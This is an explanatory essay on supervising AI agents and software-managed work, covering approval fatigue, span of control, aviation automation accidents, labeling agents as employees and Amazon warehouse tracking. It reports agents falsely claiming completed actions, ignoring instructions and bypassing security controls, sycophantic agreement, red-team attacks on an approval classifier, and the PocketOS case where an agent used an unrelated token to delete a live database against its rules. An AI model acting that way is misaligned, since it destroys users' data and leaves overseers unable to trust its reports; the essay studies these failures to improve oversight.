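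Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

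Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate may partly result from users turning approvals off, since they can then no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, which accounted for 17% of interruptions. The figures show that experienced users still pay some attention, but they don't measure what share of serious errors those users catch.

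The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. But like a confidence threshold, these questions don't protect against mistakes the model makes confidently. People are also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

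### Failures that are hard to notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints from people who had handed work to an agent. They found 4,367 posts that described an agent doing a task in a way its user had not expected, leaving out cases in which the agent lacked the ability. The posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds.

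| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

Reddit users complain about what annoys them, so these shares do not measure how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore asked 73 experienced users of agents about the 23 kinds of failure, giving each person short descriptions of five. The kinds that people judged most severe were generally also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These included bypassing a security control and falsely reporting an action as complete. One Reddit user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15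 files, although it had reported doing so.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Experience may have taught them how to deal with it. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so those who reported experiencing a false report are the ones who caught it, and the survey probably understates how common the least visible failures are. Memory is also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure before they saw the examples.

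When asked what they would do differently, users most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. This is easy to do, but one of the most common complaints was that agents ignored instructions. A more promising answer came from a participant who now reads the record of code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues want software to make this checking easier by organizing evidence around what the user asked for, because people given a raw list of every action have to work out what happened themselves.

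### How many agents can one person supervise?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even if it is only roughly right, people there oversee a great deal of work they did not do. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates she can effectively manage.

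Suppose an agent works for *w* minutes between checks, and each check takes *c* minutes. One person can then keep at most

1 + *w*/*c*

agents working without making any of them wait. If an agent works for 20 minutes and a check takes four, she can supervise six. If she also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the check takes six minutes and she can supervise only four. Both figures assume that the agents finish one after another at convenient intervals. In practice three may finish at once, and she will either keep two waiting or hurry.

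The formula also counts only how many agents she keeps busy, not how many errors she finds. A supervisor of six agents would make four-minute checks back to back all day and pass 50 checks in under three and a half hours. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands by that point in a session, though their checks were probably shorter and duller than hers. A better agent does not necessarily increase the span either, because it can work longer between checks but then there is more to examine at each one.

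Research on human organisations gives no universal number of workers that one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues report that the right number depends on the goal, the field, and how much an organisation values reliability compared with cost. For agents, they ask how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue while keeping the error rate acceptably low. A company could test this on its own work by giving supervisors two agents, then four, then eight, and measuring how many known errors they miss each time. Counting completed tasks would be misleading, because a supervisor who approves everything completes the most.

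### The PocketOS deletion

Even a supervisor with one agent may have no time to act. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

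The agent needed a credential to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It was a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's systems also accepted it for a command to delete the live data, without requiring confirmation. The backups seemed to have gone too, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

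PocketOS intended the agent to work on the test system and the token to change web addresses. But the token gave whoever held it access to everything in the account, so the agent could do far more than anyone at the company had meant to authorise. In the terms used earlier, it had control without authority. A manager can learn what an agent may do by reading its instructions, but to learn what it *can* do she has to check every credential within its reach, including ones that other people left there for other purposes.

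The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that customers could also create tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where their holder can act, but unless they also limit what the holder can do there, a token for managing the web addresses of PocketOS's live system might still have deleted its live data.

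Written rules did not prevent the deletion. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's reply said that it had broken those rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. Crane calls this a confession. It is a plausible reconstruction, but the record of the commands is better evidence.

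Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent didn't use the website. When a program sent the same command directly, the deletion took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that Railway had built its direct interface for scripts written by people who knew what they were asking for, and that it has now added the 48-hour delay there too. Any company that lets agents into its systems could check for the same gap, because its warnings and confirmation boxes may protect only the screens that people use.

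### Subordinates that do not object

The PocketOS agent acted when it should have asked. A subordinate can also do harm by going along with an order it has reason to question. Aviation researchers use the term "steep authority gradient" for a large difference in rank or experience within a crew, which can stop junior members from speaking up. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM flight engineer asked whether another airliner was still on the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, answered emphatically that it had cleared and carried on with the take-off. The two planes collided, killing 583 people.

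Researchers later found the same problem in medicine, where they attribute a significant share of errors to how senior doctors supervise. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the senior person may overestimate what the junior knows and give an incomplete instruction, or the junior may notice a problem and keep quiet. Both can happen with AI agents. A manager may tell an agent to "pay the usual account" without realising that the agent's records list two. If she then picks the wrong one, the agent may not challenge her because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

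Users often encounter agents that give way to them despite contrary evidence. Of the 17 people Mittal and colleagues asked about this, 15 had experienced it. It made up only 1.4% of the failures reported on Reddit, perhaps because people seldom complain about being agreed with. When an agent gives way to a supervisor, she loses a check she may think she has. If the payments manager asks, "This is the same supplier as last month, isn't it?" and the agent says yes, she may count that as a second opinion when it only repeats her own.

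A junior pilot may keep quiet because he fears for his career, but an agent has no such fear, so being friendlier to it will not make it object. Its developer has to train it to disagree, and its user can help by not revealing the answer she expects. The manager, for example, would have done better to ask, "Which supplier does this account belong to?"

Long chains of agents make the problem worse. Organisation theorists use "zone of indifference" for the orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents may pass a slightly wrong instruction down a chain, each complying because it breaks no rule. They want agents to stop and query requests that are permitted but odd in context.

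How often an agent should ask its user a question is difficult to settle. The users in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. Any single needless question is therefore worth asking if it might prevent a disaster, but a user who has already answered 50 may barely read the next one.

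### Testing the remedies

A company could plant errors to keep its supervisors alert. Bainbridge thought making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. A milder version is to plant a fake error in the supervisor's queue and tell her about it as soon as she has answered. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can do it safely with agents, since the dangerous command the testers saw could never run. The experiment measured attention but did not test whether repeated planting improves it. Measurement is still useful, because a manager who learns that her department catches one planted error in seven will stop relying on its signatures.

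Sampling lets a supervisor examine a few cases properly instead of skimming them all. Suppose again that an agent gets 40 of 1,000 invoices wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 at random and misses nothing will find four errors on average. If she skimmed all 1,000 and caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, she would find five or six. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual errors, but the company can use it to estimate how often the agent goes wrong and to learn in what way, so that someone can correct the matching rule. To stop errors, the reviewer should choose the 100 invoices most likely to be wrong or most expensive if they are. If half of the errors were among them, careful checking could catch 20.

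Another approach is to ask for approval only before steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking about only those should reduce fatigue, but it would not be enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The experiment did not test people who see only a few requests, each with a reason to take it seriously, and the high rejection rate for plans gives some hope that they would do better. Approving a plan is not enough either, because agents sometimes depart from approved plans.

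Someone also has to decide which steps count as irreversible, and the agent is a poor choice. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, mistook the deletion for a harmless change to a test system. A separate program can decide instead, as in auto mode, but it can also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that when the safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with cases designed to defeat it, auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers caught few dangerous commands, so that advice makes sense only if users see few enough requests to give each one real attention.

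Railway's 48-hour delay works differently, because it makes an irreversible step reversible. It also gives the supervisor time to work out what has happened, which Bainbridge's operators needed before they could take over. A payments office could hold the first payment to any new account for a day. The company would have to assign someone to check held payments within that day, or a mistaken payment would still go to the wrong supplier.

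## What goes wrong when authority is shared with a machine?

A person and a machine that share authority will sometimes disagree, and everyone who depends on them then has to know which one to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near Überlingen. One crew followed a person's instructions and the other followed a machine's. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

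Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend |
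| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, objected at once. "It says 'climb'," he told the others, and one of them answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot repeated the warning five seconds before the collision.

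The Zurich controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. He was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled both his visual collision alert and his telephones. A German controller who could see the danger rang three times without getting through. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, although it was coming from their left.

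The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of orders, whether TCAS or the controller. Under TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the altitude the Tupolev had reached when their paths crossed. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's operator told its crews to obey TCAS. The German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

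In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Code7700, a website for pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States already worked that way. TCAS has priority because its computers coordinate with each other, and because it issues an order only when the other safeguards seem to have failed, with about 35 seconds left at that height. The pilots still fly the aircraft, and the controller's authority returns once the danger has passed. But crews don't always follow the rule. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on a crew who began to obey TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. Their aircraft came within 0.6 nautical miles of another, with only 50 feet between them vertically.

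### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know about the software that was counteracting their commands. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The captain used the switches on his control wheel to bring the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

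Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and Indonesia's investigators listed that omission among the contributing factors in their 2019 report. The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. But to use them, a crew had to work out from the symptoms that the tail was the problem. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupted this kind of movement on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.

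After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond, and Boeing disclosed MCAS to them. This did not prevent a second crash. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Power to the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The crew knew about the switches and had the authority to override the software, but at that speed they could not make the override work.

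Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. When the US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS had to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. A US law passed the following month requires manufacturers to tell the regulator about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

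The limit on repetition would be useful in an office too. Suppose a payments agent treats rejected invoices as unpaid and resubmits them the next day. If a manager catches a bad payment 60% of the time, she has a 40% chance of approving it when she sees it once. If the agent submits it three times and each check is independent, the chance that she approves it at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, even though she can reject it every time. A company could prevent this by making a rejection final until a person reopens the case.

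### Rank and appearance

TCAS could issue instructions to a crew, and MCAS could move part of the aircraft by itself. A machine's title or appearance may also affect how people share work with it, even if its powers stay the same. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) tested this with 292 students. Each student spent about 20 minutes collecting parts from drawers with a partner called Chip, who knew where the parts were and carried the bins. Chip took one of three forms: a man; a robot with a face, a denim shirt and a baseball cap; or the same robot in a silver box. The written instructions described each form of Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, which made nine combinations.

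A hidden operator controlled the robot and spoke for it, following the same script every time and not knowing which rank the student had read about. The researchers also built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, and counted how often the student consulted Chip. Afterwards every student received the same scores, from 72% to 100% on the four bins, and answered questions about responsibility and blame.

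| Robot partner | Reliance (out of 5) | Student's felt responsibility (1–7) | Blame placed on robot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.60 | 4.64 | 3.39 |
| Machine-like | 4.42 | 5.02 | 3.30 |
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 3.83 |

Students felt less responsible when they worked with the human-like robot. The difference was about a third of the usual spread in their answers. They also gave that robot more credit, but no more blame. Rank had no clear effect on how responsible students felt, although they felt most responsible, at 5.24, with a machine-like subordinate.

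The "supervisor" robots got more blame and less credit than the others, although they had done the same job from the same script. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the *Dilbert* comic strip, in which the boss is undeserving and at fault for everything. The title seems to have raised students' expectations of the robot without giving it more control over the result. People might have responded better to a robot with superior knowledge, or if they had been older than these students, whose average age was 20.

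Neither appearance nor rank clearly affected reliance, although students consulted a human partner slightly more than a robot (4.73 against 4.50). Reliance and felt responsibility were almost unrelated, so a designer cannot assume that people who take a machine's advice have stopped feeling responsible for the outcome, or that people who feel responsible will question the advice.

The robots were not very different in human likeness. In a separate test, people rated the human-like one 3.69 out of 7 and the silver one 2.90. A more human-like robot might have had larger effects. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that someone was controlling it, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

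### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies now give titles to software. In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

The researchers then invited the managers to spend 20 minutes reviewing five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee in the same role. The documents were the same in all three groups. After the researchers dropped people who failed an attention check, 813 managers remained, and 713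 of them had submitted reviews that could be scored.

On average, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The main measure of reviewing was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of planted errors a manager caught (*R*) with the share of her flags that were real errors (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work scored 0.48 on average, and labeling the work as an employee's changed that average by less than 0.01.

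The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. The right-hand column below shows the tool group's average plus the label's estimated effect.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
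| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score fell by 16%, and requests for further review rose by 44%. The paper's summary calls the first figure a 16% fall in "error catching", which is slightly imprecise because false alarms also affect F1. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%.

Press accounts often give a third figure. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a magazine article by members of the research team, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18%. Neither explains the figure, which may be a slightly different estimate of the fall in the share of errors caught, since the two are close. Both also present it as a result for managers in general, although the effect appeared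 only in the smaller group. Krass, however, reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the average differences were insignificant. The paper has since gained a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* still gives about 16% for the July 2026 version and says that the label barely changed anything for most managers.

The results for the smaller group call for some caution. If the same 23% of those who finished had agents on their charts, only about 60 such managers received each description. The data are consistent with a difference between the two kinds of organisation ranging from almost no effect on F1 to about twice the reported effect. The differences in accountability met only a looser statistical standard. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention organisation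 charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the results.

Organisations also chose for themselves whether to put agents on a chart. Those that did were larger on average and keener on AI. The researchers checked whether company size, being in the technology industry or daily use of AI explained the pattern. None did, but some other difference might.

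The three descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents themselves with its help, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months and having drafted the documents for them. People might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, whatever its title. The experiment therefore tested the word "employee" together with these other details about delegation.

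Still, managers reviewed the work of Alex, the human employee, about as well as the tool's, even though he had also been on the team for six months, so being a subordinate was not enough to produce the effect. Wiles, quoted in HCAMag, explains that someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks she made a mistake, but "calling your spreadsheet Steve" may lead her to think that Steve made it. Wiles also suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. Krass describes a separate interview in which a manager said that people at her organisation ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake.

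Managers cannot easily notice this in themselves. In the survey, 66% of managers with agents on the chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

The extra requests for review may partly make up for the weaker checking, though O'Donnell treats them as a waste of the time the AI was meant to save. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, as most had, and penalised them for it if they had caught more. The employee label helped managers with agents on the chart decide more accurately whether to request one.

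Suppose that second reviewers find 37% of the remaining errors, the same rate as managers in the tool group, and that requests for review do not depend on how many errors the first manager caught. Out of 100 errors, the tool group catches 37 and its second reviewers find about 12 more, for a total of 49. The employee group catches 30 and its more frequent second reviews find about 19, which also makes 49 but requires 22 more second reviews for every 100 managers. If the employee group's second reviewers also think of the work as ALEX-3's and catch only 30% of the remaining errors, its total falls to 45. So a company that puts an agent on its organizational chart should care a good deal about who does the second review and whether that person thinks of the work as the agent's.

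### The case for partnership

These problems are reasons to be careful with shared authority, but sharing it also has benefits, including speed. If a supplier's bank details change at four o'clock, an accountant or agent with the authority to hold the payment can do so without waiting for a manager to revise the plan. TCAS works partly because it can instruct a crew without first asking a controller.

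Partners can also correct each other, whereas in a strict hierarchy the agent cannot stop the manager's mistakes. Research on human teams gives some support for spreading authority more evenly. In 2018 Lindred Greer and colleagues combined 54 studies of nearly 14,000 teams and found that more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse. The correlation was only −0.08, so hierarchy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The harm was greater in teams whose members had different skills or changed often, and both are true of an accountant working with an agent whose model the company keeps replacing. But Greer and colleagues traced the harm partly to conflict between members, and an agent has no status of its own to fight over, so spreading authority could help human-machine teams even less.

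How much partners gain from correcting each other's errors depends on their rule for settling disagreements. Suppose an accountant and an agent both check every invoice. The accountant misses 40% of forged invoices and wrongly suspects 3% of genuine ones. The agent misses 30% of forged invoices and wrongly suspects 5% of genuine ones. If their errors are independent, three possible rules give these results.

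| Rule | Forged invoices paid | Genuine invoices delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant decides alone | 40% | 3% |
| Either can hold a payment | 12% | 7.9% |
| Both must agree to hold it | 58% | 0.15% |

All three rules use the same two checkers. Letting either one hold a payment stops most of the forgeries but causes more delays. Requiring them to agree stops fewer forgeries than leaving the accountant to decide alone. The same convincing forgery might fool both checkers, which would make letting either one hold a payment less effective than it looks. The accountant may also check less carefully because she knows the agent is checking too, as the model by Athey and colleagues would predict. But even if she came to miss 60% of forgeries, only 18% would get through if either checker could hold a payment.

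The second rule works because a hold is safe. Two aircraft 35 seconds from a collision have no such safe option. Each crew must climb, descend or carry on, and the wrong choice may kill everyone. The Tupolev's copilot challenged the decision, as a good partner should, but to know he was right, his crew needed a rule they had learned before take-off. Where no safe pause exists, partners can share information and warn each other, but one must have priority, and everyone affected must know which.

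### Does a partner have to be a "colleague"?

A company can get these benefits through how it designs an agent. It can give the agent the right to hold a payment, show the accountant which records the agent checked, and write down what happens when the two disagree. Coactive design involves much the same measures, and none of them requires giving the agent a name or a place on the organisation chart.

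Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues for treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while people remain responsible for oversight. Most of this is good advice, but a company could apply it just as well to software called "invoice checker" as to software called Alex. Fuller also expects people to adopt agents more readily if leaders present them as solutions to specific frustrations at work, which leaders can do without calling them employees.

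Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, members of the same research team as Wiles, report that the label did not meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt AI, although some leaders hope it will make AI feel less foreign. The label made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, but not more willing to coach one. Managers who thought a person had written the drafts were about eight percentage points more willing to give feedback than those in the tool group.

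The best argument for a human-like partner is that people may ignore a machine that is right. Hinds and colleagues worried more about this than about people trusting robots too much, and they found that students consulted a person more than a robot. They suggested using human-like robots when people need to hand over responsibility and complacency is not a major concern, and machine-like robots when the robot may be unreliable or a person should feel responsible. By this standard, a payments agent should look like a machine, because the company depends on the accountant to catch the agent's mistakes.

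Neither experiment can settle the question, because neither changed what the machine was able to do. A better test would give some accountants an agent that can hold payments and others an agent that can only recommend. It would describe the agent as a colleague to half of each group and as software to the other half. If the right to hold payments reduced errors equally under both descriptions, companies would have little reason to use the word "colleague". If accountants took the agent's holds more seriously when they thought of it as a colleague, the label might justify some loss of personal responsibility.

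The label has so far shown little benefit and some risk, so a company would do better to work on the rules. Wiles advises in HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. If the company wants agents on its organisation chart, it could list each one under its owner's name instead of giving it its own box. The owner would also need the power to change the agent's permissions and switch it off, or she would be answering for software that somebody else controls.

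## What happens to workers and managers when software supervises?

In most of the teams described so far, a person could overrule the machine, at least officially. Under algorithmic management, software assigns people work, monitors and evaluates them, and sometimes pays or disciplines them. These workers usually still have a human manager with formal authority, but much of the real authority may lie in the software's settings.

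*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and identified six ways employers use software to control work. Employers use two to direct workers, two to evaluate them and two to discipline them.

| Purpose | Mechanism | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting | Limits a worker's information or choices | The freelancing site Upwork sends a warning when a worker types "Skype" or "phone" to a client |
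| Direct | Recommending | Suggests what to do next | A crisis text line moves messages that mention ibuprofen up its volunteers' queue |
| Evaluate | Recording | Collects detailed data, often as the work happens | Lorry companies log speed, braking and lane departures |
| Evaluate | Rating | Turns data and opinions into scores | Passengers' ratings become a driver's average |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers and finds others | A ride-hailing company deactivates drivers whose average is too low |
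| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives more work, better pay or points | An employer scores its salespeople's deals as shots in a basketball game |

Employers had versions of all this before algorithms. Assembly lines set the pace of work, and rule books determined who got promoted. Kellogg and colleagues argue that, compared with these older methods, software collects more kinds of data, gives feedback immediately, takes in information from customers as well as managers, and is harder for workers to understand. It also makes small time savings worth pursuing. The delivery company UPS found that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million.

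The mechanisms are stronger when combined. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company where software recommended which customers the salespeople should approach. The salespeople could not see the reasons, often disagreed, and depended on commission, so they only pretended to follow the advice. The company eventually fired many of them, which made the recommendations orders in practice.

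### A picker's shift

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and followed three of their online communities between 2020 and 2022. They did not speak to managers or enter the warehouses, and Amazon may have changed its rules since. The shift described below combines several workers' accounts.

An Amazon picker, who collects the items customers have ordered, begins by scanning her badge. This logs her in and links everything she scans to her name. Her scanner displays the next location, where she scans the container, the shelf and the item. Amazon stores goods wherever there is space, as Kellogg and colleagues explain, so she cannot rely on her own knowledge of where things are. If the system breaks down, she has no way to find the items.

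The software measures the time between scans and calculates each picker's rate, the number of items picked per hour. The rate is shown in the corner of a screen and rises and falls all day. According to the workers' online discussions, the standard for new pickers was over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. That allows 18 seconds per item, or fewer than nine at the peak, whether the item is a chocolate bar or a popcorn machine. One worker said a manager would treat 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance without a good excuse.

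If the conveyor stops or the scanner logs a worker out, she may go a few minutes without scanning anything. The system records this as "time off task", and she has to explain the gap to her manager. He can clear the record if he believes her, but otherwise he may give her a warning. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

A person still makes some of the most important decisions, and the worker's relationship with that person matters. The software once recorded an hour of one woman's work as a break. Her managers accepted her explanation, and she thought this was because she got on well with them. Software may reduce favouritism in measuring work, but managers here could still show it when they corrected the measurements.

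Workers also learn to improve their numbers. A picker given a spread-out route may log out for five minutes so that the system passes the route to someone else and gives her a better one. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them all in one place. Another, who stocked shelves, scanned ten identical books in a row and then shelved them in one pile. Friends scanned items for each other during bathroom breaks.

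Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers made dull jobs bearable by competing to beat their quotas. The games gave workers some control, but they also served the employer by keeping output up. Only some of the warehouse tricks help the employer in this way. Choosing a more efficient order of work may save time, but logging out of a bad route leaves it for a colleague. If the worker with the ten books miscounts, the company's stock records will be wrong.

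Managers can also distort the data. One worker said managers hid hours in the system to make their department's output per hour look better. Anyone who uses these figures to set next year's target may therefore be basing it on a pace that nobody achieved.

### How common are the tools?

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to penalising poor performance. The OECD's summary reports that 90% of US managers said their firms used at least one of them, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

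These figures include ordinary software, because the definition does not require AI and covers tools that only collect data about workers. A firm with an electronic timesheet could count. The number of tools a firm uses is more informative. According to the OECD's page on AI and work, 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. In Europe, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67% reported tools that monitor them, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good work (23%) than to punish bad work (14%).

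Sixty per cent of managers who used algorithmic management tools said that their decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. Managers also often reported higher job satisfaction, according to the full study, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). US managers commonly thought that the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

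Nearly two thirds of the managers using these tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability after a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. These answers may understate the problems, because the survey did not ask workers, and a manager may not know when the software has made a mistake about someone else's work.

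Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, and almost two thirds said their firms consulted workers. Workers may see this differently. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with how their employer communicated about algorithms or felt they could influence decisions about using them. The same study concluded that employers can prevent much of the harm by telling workers how the software is used.

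### Injuries, stress and pay

Amazon's warehouses have received the most scrutiny over injuries. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for labour, found that these warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described a 2020 internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries, and another from 2021 that estimated that a picker's risk of injury rose after about 1,940 picks in a shift.

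The limit of 1,940 picks, spread over ten hours, is 194 an hour, slightly below the starting rate that Cheon and Erickson's workers described. At the peak-season rate of 420 an hour, a picker would reach the limit in under five hours. The two sources may describe different kinds of warehouse, so the comparison is rough. Amazon disputes the Senate report and says a later internal review found the 2020 analysis flawed. Comparing companies also cannot separate the effect of tracking software from that of robots, heavier goods or more thorough injury reporting. But a system that counts items and not strain gives workers and managers a reason to accept more strain in order to raise the count.

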